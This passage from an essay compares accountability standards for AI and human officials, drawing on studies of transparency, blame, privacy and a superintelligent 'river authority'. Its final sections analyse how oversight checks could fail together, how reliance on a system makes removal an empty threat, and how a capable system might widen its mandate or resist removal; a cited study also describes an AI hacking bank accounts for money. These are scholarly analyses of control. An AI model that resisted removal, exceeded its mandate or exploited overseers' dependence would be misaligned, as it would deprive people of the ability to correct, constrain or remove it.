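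*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) offers a measure that a government-wide auditor could use. It compares the number of people whom every decision-maker fails with the number expected by chance. If three agencies each wrongly refuse 10 percent of claimants, about one claimant in 1,000 would be wrongly refused by all three by chance. An auditor who found 20 in 1,000 would have good reason to look for a shared cause.

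### What a forum may look at

A court can demand an official's files, but it can't record the official's thoughts or make the official decide the same case 500 times. An AI governor's overseers could do something close to both. The argument for letting them has four steps:

1. A forum should see as much of a binding decision as it can without wronging anyone or spending more than the information is worth.
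2. With human officials, the main limit is their own right to privacy.
3. An AI system has no right to privacy.
4. A forum may therefore look further into an AI governor than into a human one.

Unlike the arguments about errors, the privacy argument does not assume that AI is more dangerous than people. An AI governor that made fewer mistakes than any clerk would still have to open its records. But an AI's lack of a right to privacy only removes an objection to inspecting those records, and the reason to inspect them is that its decisions bind people who may need to challenge them.

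Most people would accept the third step for today's systems. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses "thought logging", a technique that researchers hope will record what an AI system believes and wants as it works. Doing this to people without their consent would violate their privacy. Chalmers notes that few people think current AI systems have privacy rights, because the standard view is that they are not conscious and do not matter morally for their own sake.

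Chalmers considers it entirely possible that some future systems will be conscious and capable of rational reflection, in which case people would have to weigh the systems' privacy against human safety. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) had already proposed a right to privacy for robots, though as a "provocation" to those who wanted complete transparency.

Such a system might suffer worse wrongs than a loss of privacy. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a conscious computer emulation of a human brain. To make her safe, a company watches her constantly, tricks her into thinking she has escaped, erases her memory and adjusts her mind whenever she makes the wrong choice. They argue that treating Emma this way would be deeply wrong, and that there is a strong presumption against creating such systems until someone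 resolves the ethical problems. MINT Research's *AI Welfare* describes work by Long, Sebo and Sims that raises similar concerns about surveillance, deception and shutdown.

If an AI governor were like Emma, many of the tools that make an AI easy to hold to account would have to be morally justified. Secret trials would involve deceiving her, replay might mean creating and discarding copies of her, and a repair might amount to brainwashing. A government wanting to keep these tools would do better to give power only to systems that are very unlikely to have interests of their own. It could also deny AI legal rights. According to MINT Research, some US states have done this by banning AI personhood, but a law would not settle whether it was wrong to treat the system this way.

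An AI with moral interests would not necessarily have a human-style right to privacy. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that an AI person's rights would depend on its nature, and that many human rights come from biological wants and needs. People want privacy partly to avoid shame and to protect intimate relationships. An AI might have neither concern but still have reason to fear that anyone who could read its thoughts could manipulate it.

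Even a full right would have limits. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, ask what US law should do if some future AI systems count as persons with a right to continued existence. They do not advocate such rights for current systems. They conclude that the law could still require an off-switch, with regular safety reviews, as long as the switch suspends the system reversibly and preserves its weights and state. They compare this to quarantine and pre-trial detention, which restrict a person's liberty to protect others. By similar reasoning, a court could probably order an inspection of an AI official's thoughts if it had a good reason, but continuous logging would be harder to justify.

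The second step of the privacy argument is weaker than it looks, because files are often kept closed to protect someone other than the official. A judge seals the records of a child custody case to protect the family. The family's privacy would matter just as much if a machine replaced the judge.

Complete logs make this problem worse. The widow's entry would contain her husband's diagnosis and her bank details, and replaying 10,000 claims would mean keeping 10,000 families' files. Thieves might steal the files, or the police might ask to search them for something unrelated. Chalmers compares logging's effect on an AI's users to the effect of monitoring private conversations or journals. A widow who needed to explain that her husband had been violent might tell a clerk who could leave it out of the notes, but not a system that recorded everything.

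An agency can limit the harm to privacy by giving claimants their own records, the auditor the full archive and the public only statistics. It could also delete old files, but each deletion removes a case that the auditor might later need to replay. Keeping files until the appeal deadline would protect claimants who complain promptly, but not those refused because of a fault that nobody discovered until years later. The case for more disclosure is therefore strongest for the model, its settings and its test results, and much weaker for the claims.

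### Would the reason apply to a person?

To test whether a double standard is mere prejudice against machines, Hill imagines new and diverse kinds of humans whose minds change as fast as AI does and who might be just as indifferent to other people. Hill argues that nobody should entrust decisions to them either. If Hill is right, the higher standard is a response to unstable and unfamiliar thinking, whether in humans or machines.

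The same test works for other justifications. If a reason for treating an AI governor strictly would apply equally to a human with the same feature, the difference in treatment comes from applying one principle to different cases. For example, a corrupt official whom a president has promised to pardon has little fear of prison, so that official also needs closer control in advance.

On scale, an AI system should be compared with the person who writes the manual that all thousand offices follow, since that person's misreading could also wrong a million people. Governments should therefore demand more checks on a manual than on one clerk's decision. Scale does not justify requiring staged introduction and independent review for an AI system while letting an equally influential manual take effect overnight.

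The argument from privacy is harder to test because every human has some interest in privacy. But a judge has little privacy while hearing a case in open court, where the public may watch and report what the judge says. Overseers may examine a judge or an AI system as far as the rights of everyone affected allow. If an AI system turned out to have morally relevant interests, the same principle would require its overseers to examine less of it.

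The test does not establish which features matter. Someone could call "being a machine" a feature that no human has, so anyone defending a stricter standard for AI still has to explain why a feature makes power more dangerous or scrutiny less harmful. Requiring AI to make fewer mistakes than people merely because it is AI would fail the test, since nobody would require this of an equally reliable person whose mistakes were equally familiar, scattered and easy to correct.

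Lawmakers could apply the test by writing rules about features instead of about AI. A statute might require a staged introduction for any procedure that applies one reading of the law to more than 100,000 people a year, and extra trials for any decision-maker whose errors its supervisors cannot yet predict. The VA's pension program follows rules that staff wrote and can read, so it might need few of the extra trials. A large learned model would need many more. A new manual for a million claimants would need the staged introduction even if only human clerks used it.

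## The objection that one standard should apply to both

A law that regulates features instead of machines is close to the one-standard view. Defenders of that view also want the rules to depend on the decision and its stakes. Their best-known argument is about transparency. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that regulators hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how well people can explain their own decisions.

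Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. For sensitive work such as parole and medical screening, they also want certification beforehand and regular independent review, which they call the "Rolls Royce standard". But they would hold a parole officer to the same standard as a program. They object to proposals that set a condition for AI that no judge or doctor has to meet. In 2018, for example, a House of Lords committee said that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. The committee also wanted regulators in fields such as law and medicine to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even when those systems are less accurate.

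### The reasons people give

Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three levels of explaining behaviour. A physical explanation describes matter, a design explanation describes how parts work together, and an intentional explanation cites beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, someone who asks her why wants to hear those reasons, not an account of her neurons. A judge who gives reasons for a sentence also offers an intentional explanation. The judge lists the considerations and perhaps their weight, but doesn't reveal the mental process that produced the weights.

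These reasons can be wrong about what caused the decision, and we usually accept them anyway. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that we should accept similar explanations from machines. A car insurer's program, for example, could show how much a driver's age and night-time trips affected her premium, or show that she would have paid less if she had done no more than 10 percent of her driving at night. A pension agency could tell the widow that her claim would have succeeded if the death certificate had listed a disease connected with her husband's service. She would see the mistake at once, because the certificate does list such a disease.

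Much of the evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from psychology. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Including the switches they reported noticing only afterwards, they detected no more than 26 percent.

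Participants who did not notice that the pictures had been switched defended a choice they had not made, with as much confidence, detail and emotion as when the pictures had not been switched. Some praised features that only the face they had rejected had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. A few participants gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so some trace of the real reason could survive.

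The experiment shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, but it did not measure how often officials give false reasons for real decisions. Its participants picked the more attractive of two strangers, a choice with no rules or consequences. A claims official works from a file and a manual, so a colleague can check the official's reasons against both.

However, courts leave a lot of room for hidden reasons. Zerilli and colleagues point out that appeal judges rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest, and that a judge who has settled on a fair result may then search the precedents for something to justify it. They also cite a review that found pre-trial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors.

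Critics could still argue that AI needs a stricter standard because one program can decide millions of cases. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human decisions can also affect a great many people, as when a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country or an official sends an army abroad. High stakes call for more transparency whether a human or an AI decides.

Defenders of a single standard have a bolder reply to the argument that officials can be shamed, dismissed or imprisoned, while programs cannot. They say people need these threats because they have motives to misbehave, so sanctions only make people behave as well as machines would without them. This is persuasive for a program with no interest in the result, but it fails for an obedient "AI henchman", which can misbehave without bad motives of its own because it serves its principal's.

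Their argument also covers only explanations, and it does not imply that AI should be allowed as many mistakes as staff. They concede that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if it became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people. An agency would have little reason to adopt a system that was no more accurate or fair than its staff. AI has improved so much since 2018 that this concession may now apply to much routine public work.

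### Design faults and uninterpretable features

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that explaining a decision by beliefs and desires, as we do with humans, is sometimes not enough. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max operated by Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. Software that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on one sensor, which malfunctioned. Explained in those terms, the software believed that the plane was climbing and decided to push the nose down. An investigator also needs to know that the design allowed one bad sensor to bring down a plane.

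Human behaviour sometimes needs this kind of explanation too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear at strangers, the disorder explains the behaviour better than a wish to insult them. But scientists often cannot trace a person's decision to the wiring of the brain, whereas engineers can often trace a program's output to its design and then change the design. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people have more responsibility for what their algorithms decide than for what other people decide. They also start from a principle that Zerilli and colleagues accept, that any decision-maker should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. Since software can be made more transparent than people can, they conclude that we should demand more transparency from it by default, though the benefits of a powerful but opaque system could override that default.

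This is a good argument for giving investigators access to the design, but the widow's letter need not describe it. She could receive the same kind of reasons from a program as from a clerk, while an auditor could examine far more of the program than of the clerk. A defender of one standard could accept this, because the difference comes from applying a single principle to both.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns systems whose workings nobody can put into words. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures made up of 1,200 pixels. One of the features it relies on might be

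*x*₁⁷ · (1/*x*₂³) · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅

where each *x* is the colour of a pixel. The network may be very accurate, but nobody can translate this feature into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". A second program could offer an approximate translation, but nobody could confirm that it was faithful. It might be true that the network would have seen a dog if one pixel had been blue, but the same pixel might make no difference in the next picture. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that for such systems only a design explanation is available.

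This argument matters less for pension claims than for pictures, because claimants already understand the facts that decide a claim, such as a date of marriage or a cause of death. But a system that reads scanned certificates also works from pixels, and it may make its mistake at that step. If it does, the widow can still use an explanation that shows what the system read on the certificate, and she does not need to know how it recognised the letters.

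A design explanation of an uninterpretable system may also be of little use. An auditor who receives the formula above has full disclosure but still doesn't know why the network selects it. The auditor may learn more from trials.

### Do stated reasons bind the speaker?

Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that comparing opaque people with opaque machines leaves out what people do after they give a reason. A recruiter who rejects a candidate for lack of experience will face criticism for hiring an equally inexperienced candidate the next day. The recruiter therefore has an incentive to apply the stated reason from then on, even if it was originally made up. Philosophers call this "mindshaping", because people who describe their own minds also commit to living up to the description.

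Peters finds support in follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiment. When participants chose between the same faces again, those who had fallen for the trick tended to pick the face they had defended. In another study, experimenters misled people about how they had rated a political statement, and many then defended the opposite view. The change was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

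These results suggest that giving a reason makes people more predictable, but a planted reason worked as well as a real one. That predictability also doesn't help the person whom the original decision harmed. Peters infers that people mostly keep to their stated reasons, since others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. That inference is weaker for officials, because a widow sees only her own refusal and cannot tell whether the official applied the same reason to anyone else.

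Peters contrasts people with AI systems in which one model makes decisions and another explains them. A common explainer called LIME makes small changes to the inputs, checks how the decision changes and lists the inputs that seemed to matter. It cannot alter the model that decides. If LIME lists age as the reason a system judged a prisoner likely to reoffend, when the system relied on ethnicity, the explanation will stay false until a programmer notices. A parole officer who gave the same false explanation might start to rely on age.

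Large language models do not fit this description, because the same model can write both the decision and the reasons. A model produces each word from the text so far, including what it has already written, so a reason it gives early in a conversation can affect what it decides later. If it writes out its reasoning before deciding, the reasoning may help cause the decision. The separation Peters relies on is therefore missing, at least within one conversation.

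Much of Peters's contrast still holds between conversations. An agency would probably start a new conversation for each claim, so the reason the model gave the widow would not affect how it decides the next one. The model also has no reputation to lose. The agency could make up for this by showing the model its earlier reasons, as a court consults its precedents, or by having the developer train it to decide consistently with its explanations.

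An auditor could test whether a model's stated reasons bind its later decisions. Suppose the model has refused 1,000 claims, each time on the stated ground that the marriage was too short. The auditor reruns the claims with longer marriages, once with the model's earlier reasons included in the input and once without. If the reasons bind the model, its decisions should depend more on the length of the marriage when they are included. If the length of the marriage makes no difference in either run, the reasons were false and had no influence on later decisions.

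The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, whose argument Peters summarises, thinks that institutions set human decision-makers apart from AI. Judges and officials work within professional norms and checks by colleagues, which can make up for one person's biases. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* compares regulators to a solicitor, who must be prepared to give all the reasons for their advice even though clients often follow it without hearing them. Public decision-makers likewise face appeals and scrutiny. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that we know the social norms behind human decisions, which makes them easier to understand even when no reasons are given.

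Zerilli and colleagues doubt that groups correct individuals so reliably. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person gave a reason, even one as empty as needing to make copies. They admit that a photocopier queue is not a public committee, and the experiment is very weak evidence about appeal courts. The weak accountability of many human officials is better evidence that institutions often fail to do what Maclure expects of them.

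A government can replace a human decision-maker with a program and keep the institutions that review decisions. The tribunal that hears appeals against clerks can also hear appeals against a program. Maclure's point is a stronger objection to an agency that replaces the clerk, the supervisor and the appeal panel with copies of one model, because nobody would be left to correct the model's mistakes.

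### The cost of excluding a better system

A requirement that keeps an AI system out of use can harm people it would have served better than human staff do. In response to this concern, Daniel Castro, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, advises regulators to allow and prohibit the same actions for AI as the law does for people, and to judge AI by its performance instead of its methods.

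Suppose a million people a year claim pensions they are entitled to (the figures here are invented). Human staff wrongly refuse 8 percent of them and an AI system would wrongly refuse 5 percent, but the law bars any AI system that wrongly refuses more than 2 percent. Staff therefore wrongly refuse 80,000 people a year, 30,000 more than the system would have.

This is a strong objection to a fixed error limit, and anyone who proposes such a limit should have to repeat the calculation with real figures. But the result depends on several assumptions.

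One assumption behind this objection is that the rule does not speed up progress. Suppose the rule keeps AI out for *T* years, until a developer who wants the contract produces a system that meets the 2 percent limit. Without the rule, the agency would have used the 5 percent system for *U* years before getting a 2 percent one. If *U* is at least as long as *T*, the rule adds 30,000 wrongful refusals in each of the first *T* years. It then prevents 30,000 in each of the remaining *U* − *T* years, because the 2 percent system makes 20,000 a year and the 5 percent system makes 50,000. The rule therefore prevents more wrongful refusals than it adds only if *U* is more than twice *T*.

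| Years of exclusion (*T*) | Years at 5 percent without the rule (*U*) | Wrongful refusals over *U* years with the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 120,000 | 150,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 180,000 | 150,000 |

A strict limit is therefore easier to defend when a better system is nearly ready and the developer needs pressure to finish it than when nobody knows how to build one. The limit could even delay progress if developers need experience with real claims to improve their systems.

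The calculation also assumes that appeals correct the same share of wrongful refusals whether staff or the AI system made them. If appeals correct half of the staff's 80,000 errors, 40,000 remain. If they correct only a tenth of the AI system's 50,000, perhaps because claimants assume that a computer must be right or cannot tell what to challenge, 45,000 remain. The AI system would then leave more people without their money despite making fewer errors. Appeals would have to correct at least a fifth of its errors for it to do as well as the staff. This is a reason to insist on clear notices and easy appeals even where a tight error limit would be a mistake.

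Automation may also increase the number of decisions. An agency that could review pensions at almost no cost might review each one twice as often. If reviews of valid pensions rose from one million to two million, an error rate of 5 percent would produce 100,000 wrongful decisions, compared with the staff's 80,000. The automated system would make as many wrongful decisions as the staff once it reached 1.6 million reviews.

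The 5 percent error rate also has to hold in use. If the system achieved it on old claims but wrongly refuses 9 percent after a change in the law, excluding the system would have protected people. Correlated errors also matter, because 50,000 wrongful refusals that fall on the same kind of claimant may do more harm than 80,000 scattered ones.

A legislature often has better options than admitting the system fully or excluding it. It could let the system grant claims on its own and send every proposed refusal to staff, much as the VA did. In the example, staff would receive the 50,000 valid claims that the system would have wrongly refused. If they approved half of these, 25,000 wrongful refusals would remain, far fewer than either the staff or the system would make alone. If they accepted every proposed refusal, all 50,000 would remain, still fewer than the 80,000 that staff would make alone.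 The agency would have to check separately that the system wasn't granting too many invalid claims.

The number of claims the staff rescue may depend on the information the system gives them. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* argues that people often struggle to work with a system that gives no explanations, so an accurate but opaque system can make the final decisions worse. In that situation, requiring reasons can have drawbacks but can also reduce errors.

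### Waymo's crash record and its freeway ban

Driverless cars are a real case of a machine that has a better record than people and still faces special restrictions. Fortune reported both in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On 11 November, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, but its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

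The ban looks like a double standard, since no state bans human drivers from its freeways when several of them drive into roadworks. It may also be dangerous, because some of the passengers who lost their freeway rides will have gone by ordinary car. If the 82 percent figure holds on freeways, human drivers there have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymos do.

But a state can suspend the licence of a person who drives around a police roadblock. Waymo's cars share their software, so they are closer to one driver with many cars than to many drivers. When several make the same mistake, the state has reason to think the others would too. An average over 270 million miles is also very little evidence of how the cars handle a rare situation such as a freeway closure, where one bad response could hurt road workers or cause a pile-up. The company had also issued two recalls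 by the end of November, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

California stopped Waymo's cars on the type of road where they had gone wrong and let them keep running where their record was good. That is faster and broader than anything a state does to human drivers, but it is defensible as long as the state lifts the ban once Waymo has fixed the fault. The longer the ban lasts after that, the stronger the argument that it does more harm than good. Banning the cars from all roads would have been much harder to justify, because it would have replaced half a million rides a week with more dangerous ones.

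### Who gets the blame

If people condemn machines for acts they would forgive in humans, a stricter standard for AI governors might simply write that prejudice into law. Psychologists have studied whether people do this by asking them to assign blame in hypothetical cases. Many of these experiments cannot answer the question because the human and the machine in them do different things.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies with British and American participants. In the first, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. The AI had committed a crime and the user had made an innocent request, so the gap need not reflect harshness towards the machine.

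The third study comes much closer to a fair test. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. They had 160 people judge the swapped versions and compared their answers with those of earlier participants who had judged the originals. People blamed the human more than the AI for each of the four acts.

| What the human or AI did | Average blame for a human | Average blame for an AI |
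|---|---|---|
| Gave an order to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked them on that order | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money to be made | 50 | 26 |
| Chose hacking as the way to make it | 94 | 74 |

Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to disobey. The two versions went to people recruited for separate studies, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. The studies also used one fictional crime and measured what people said, so they may not predict how people would judge a public agency. In another of the five studies, the story included a developer who had skipped or ignored safety tests. This lowered participants' ratings of the human user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

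Other experiments that compare humans and machines in the same situation have had mixed results. Carro and Lagnado cite an experiment set on a farm, in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. They cite another in which people blamed a robot more than a human for not choosing the greater good in a moral dilemma. In research on cars that a person and a computer drive together, one team found that people blamed the computer less when both made a mistake, while another found that they blamed automated drivers more. Whether people blame the machine more or less seems to depend on the job and on what they expect a machine to be good at.

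*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of experiment, on who gets the blame when the law does not allow it to fall on the machine. In it, 199 Americans acted as jurors, each judging two of four accidents involving generative AI, such as the loss of a business's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks, 69 (36 percent) assigned the AI some fault in at least one case.

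The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again. One participant had first assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. In the second round, the same participant assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user, lowering the company's share even though the AI's 15 percent had to be reassigned. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on some of its share. Many of these participants had scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. When the researchers allowed for that, they still found a shift towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers.

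This study does not compare a machine with a person who did the same thing, so it cannot show prejudice against either. The participants also decided alone and online, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. But the study identifies a danger for people who deal with an AI governor. A jury that could not blame the pension system might instead blame the widow for not sending a clearer scan. A legislature could prevent this by making the agency legally responsible for the system's whole share.

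Blame is a poor measure of how strict a standard people want. Someone may blame a program very little because it could not have chosen otherwise, and for the same reason want it tested thoroughly before it has any power.

There is more direct evidence of bias in the explanations people demand. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who point out that judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision. The researchers think people are stricter with algorithms because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. If so, some of the demand for transparency rests on a mistake, but correcting it would not necessarily lead people to demand less of machines. People who realised how little they understood a judge's decisions might reasonably ask the judge for more explanation.

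### Distrust and consent

Even if some distrust of AI is prejudice, a government cannot disregard it, because distrust may be evidence that something is wrong with a system. If confidence in a pension system collapses in one region after many people there lose their payments, an auditor should investigate there, because the claimants may have noticed a fault that the tests missed. Distrust is much weaker evidence if it is just as common among people who have never dealt with the system, or if it stays the same when the error rate halves. The agency can answer this kind of distrust with better evidence of how the system performs, and lawmakers should give the distrust less weight as that evidence improves.

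A separate claim is that people must accept a decision-maker before it has authority over them. Most countries with juries would not abolish them because a study found that professional judges made fewer mistakes. A legislature might similarly decide that only a human may take away someone's pension. Data on AI errors is relevant to whether that rule is wise, but it does not entitle an agency to ignore the rule. Requiring public consent is not a double standard, because even a brilliant human administrator has no authority to decide claims without a lawful appointment.

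Confusing an AI system's accuracy with public consent to its use leads to bad arguments on both sides. A supporter may treat a low error rate as permission to use the system, and an opponent may cite a hostile opinion poll as evidence that it is inaccurate.

Requiring public consent can cause harm, and the harm may fall on people other than those who withhold consent. In the example with a million claims, keeping human decisions would spare voters their unease about machines, but 30,000 more claimants a year would go without pensions they were owed. A legislature that insists on human decisions should at least publish that number and pay for enough staff to reduce it.

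It could also let claimants choose whether staff or the AI system decides their claim. If the widow knew that staff wrongly refuse 8 percent of valid claims and the AI system 5 percent, she could decide whether a human decision was worth the extra risk. That would respect people who object to a machine without forcing their choice on everyone else. Individual choice would not work for a decision such as an interest rate, which applies to everyone.

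## The objection that the standard could not be enforced on a more capable governor

Even a strict standard with full public support achieves little if nobody can tell when the governor breaks it. An auditor can tell that the pension system misread the widow's death certificate by reading the certificate. Overseers might have no such way to check the work of a governor far more capable than they are. Rost develops this objection at length. It concerns AI systems much stronger than today's, although some of the difficulties have already appeared.

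### A superintelligent governor with limited powers

Rost does not imagine a machine ruling the world. The arrangement in question, which Rost calls "bounded superintelligent authority", has five features:

- An AI system far more capable than any person or human institution, across a broad range of government work, holds a defined office.
- A constitution confines it to a particular field, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty.
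- National, regional and local governments keep full authority over everything else.
- Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the office.
- The office lapses unless they periodically renew it.

Rost also assumes that the system tries to do its job. If it pursued aims of its own, the design of its office would hardly matter.

Suppose three countries give such a system authority to divide the water of a river they share. In a dry spring, the system orders one country to leave a fifth of its fields unplanted. The farmers there want to know why, and their parliament wants to know whether the order was a mistake.

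Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that governors and governed have roughly similar minds. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but a diligent citizen can get through it because the two think in broadly the same way. Legislators know less about money than central bankers do, but with help from economists they can tell whether inflation is on target.

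People might be unable to understand a governor's reasoning for two reasons, opacity and incomprehensibility. Opacity means that they lack the tools or the access to inspect it. Rost's example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its developer kept the workings secret, and in 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using it as long as they received warnings about its limits. People could have understood COMPAS if they had been able to inspect it. Incomprehensibility means that people could not follow the reasoning even with full access. If the river authority's order came from weighing millions of interacting possibilities in a way no human mind could, publishing every step would not help the farmers understand it.

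Rost expects a superintelligent governor to be incomprehensible, because a system that reasoned only in ways people can follow would lose the advantage that justified appointing it. That seems too strong, because finding a good answer is often much harder than checking one. Most passengers could not draw up a national rail timetable, but they could check whether two trains need the same platform at the same time. Similarly, the river authority might need extraordinary reasoning to find a plan that keeps every reservoir above its minimum level, but ordinary hydrologists might still be able to confirm that it does. They would find it harder to check a plan justified only by the claim that it would prevent a war over water in forty years.

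### Why the checks would fail together

In human institutions, a strong check can make up for a weak one. For example, a central banker who is hard to remove still has to publish votes and answer questions. Rost argues that transparency, answerability and sanction would lose the independence that makes this possible under a superintelligent governor.

Even if the river authority published all its data and calculations, the parliament's experts could not follow them. A minister could demand an explanation and receive a fluent one, but could not tell whether it was sound. The parliament could vote against renewal, but it would not know whether the order to leave fields unplanted was a blunder or had saved the region from a worse drought. Each check depends on the ability to judge the governor's conduct independently, so losing that ability weakens all of them.

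Suppose each of the three checks fails to catch serious misconduct one time in five. If they fail independently, misconduct gets past all three one time in 125. But if they always fail together, because the overseers don't understand what the governor has done, it gets past all three one time in five.

Sanction depends less on understanding than Rost's argument suggests. The parliament could replace the river authority every five years without judging its conduct. But an authority that had governed superbly would then lose office just as soon as one that had governed badly. Fixed removal is a form of control because it limits how much damage a governor can do, but it does not hold the governor to account for anything or give the farmers an answer. Rost's argument is therefore more convincing about accountability than about control.

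### Which failures technology might fix

Rost tests the superintelligent governor against six requirements and sorts its failures by what would fix them. Contingent failures result from the current state of technology. Structural failures would remain however engineers built the system. Better institutions might fix some of these, but fixing the others would require political theory that nobody has yet written.

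| Requirement | Why the governor would fail it | Rost's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Overseers cannot judge its conduct | Contingent |
| Openness to correction | Nobody has shown how to stop so capable a system from resisting | Contingent, but open to dispute |
| Limited scope | Good results tempt governments to widen its mandate | Structural; better design may help |
| Resilience | A single system is a single point of failure | Structural; better design may help |
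| Legitimacy | Citizens cannot follow its reasons | Structural; needs new theory |
| Freedom from domination | The capability gap gives it power that nobody controls | Structural; needs new theory |

The failure of accountability counts as contingent because researchers might learn to read a model's reasoning, and a forum could then judge the reasons it gave. Rost cautions that each part of accountability may be a technical problem, but their collapse together is structural in a way that "contingent" may understate. Rost also accepts that the failure of legitimacy would become contingent if the governor's reasoning proved merely opaque. Much of the classification therefore depends on a fact about future machines that nobody can yet establish.

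The verdict may be circular, because the six requirements come largely from democratic and republican theory, in which citizens should be able to understand and contest what their governors do. A system that by definition outthinks everybody seems certain to fail them. Rost replies that a rigged test would have failed every existing institution, whereas these requirements give mixed results. Central banks largely satisfy accountability, while sentencing software partly fails on legitimacy. Rost also admits that the requirements embody democratic commitments, and proposes asking of each failure whether the fault lies with the governor or with theories developed without such a governor in mind.

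The mixed results only partly answer the objection, because none of those institutions involves a governor beyond human understanding. Rost also calls a capability gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the governor well enough for the usual checks to work, so it is true by definition that the checks fail once the gap is radical. The open question is whether a real governor would create such a gap, and for which decisions. There might be one for a river authority's forty-year plan but never for pension claims, where the facts that settle a case stay simple however capable the system is.

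### Removal as an empty threat

Overseers who detect misconduct may still be unable to punish it if the state can no longer function without the system. A government will normally remove a faulty governor only if keeping it would do more harm than losing it. The more the state relies on the system, the more harm its loss would do, and the more misconduct the government will tolerate.

Suppose a benefits system that handles a million claims a month starts wrongly refusing 20,000 of them (the figures are invented). If the remaining staff could process only a tenth of the claims, switching the system off would leave 900,000 people waiting. Most ministers would keep it running while engineers looked for the fault. If the staff could process 99 percent of the claims, only 10,000 people would wait, and ministers could credibly threaten to switch the system off.

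Governments can become dependent on AI systems that are not superintelligent. The US military kept using Claude after the government had banned it, and Kentucky's social work stayed automated after the state withdrew a faulty system. A more capable governor would probably increase this dependence, since there would be more work that only it could do.

Rost describes three ways a limited mandate could grow. Legislatures might see the system doing well and vote to give it more work. In a pandemic or a financial crash, it might exceed its powers so successfully that everyone approved afterwards. And because public problems overlap, an authority over river water might soon have good reason to deal with power stations and fertiliser. Each extension could have proper democratic approval, yet after twenty years the countries might have nobody left who could manage the river.

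A formal limit on a mandate helps only if somebody can enforce it. In the European Union, national parliaments can object that a proposed law should be left to individual countries. In 2012, twelve of them did so, which for the first time was enough to force the European Commission to review a proposal. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because governments did not support it. Rost points out that the Commission was free to maintain the proposal despite the objections.

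A superintelligent governor might also resist removal. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost observes that Roman dictators lived among people who expected them to step down and could ruin their reputation if they didn't. A superintelligent system would accept removal if it valued doing so, if engineers had made resistance impossible or if it were too weak to resist. Nobody knows how to guarantee those values or build those constraints for a system that capable, and the premise that it is superintelligent rules out weakness. Rost also allows that the system might decide for itself that keeping human trust was the best way to govern. However, a system that accepted removal for that reason might later reach a different conclusion.

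A manual backup does not have to perform as well as the governor. The river countries could have engineers divide the water by a simple emergency formula for two weeks every year. They would waste some water, but they would learn whether they could still remove the authority.

### Several systems and human overseers

If people cannot judge a superintelligent governor, perhaps other AI systems can. Rost assumes a single governor for simplicity but thinks any workable proposal would probably need several systems that check one another.

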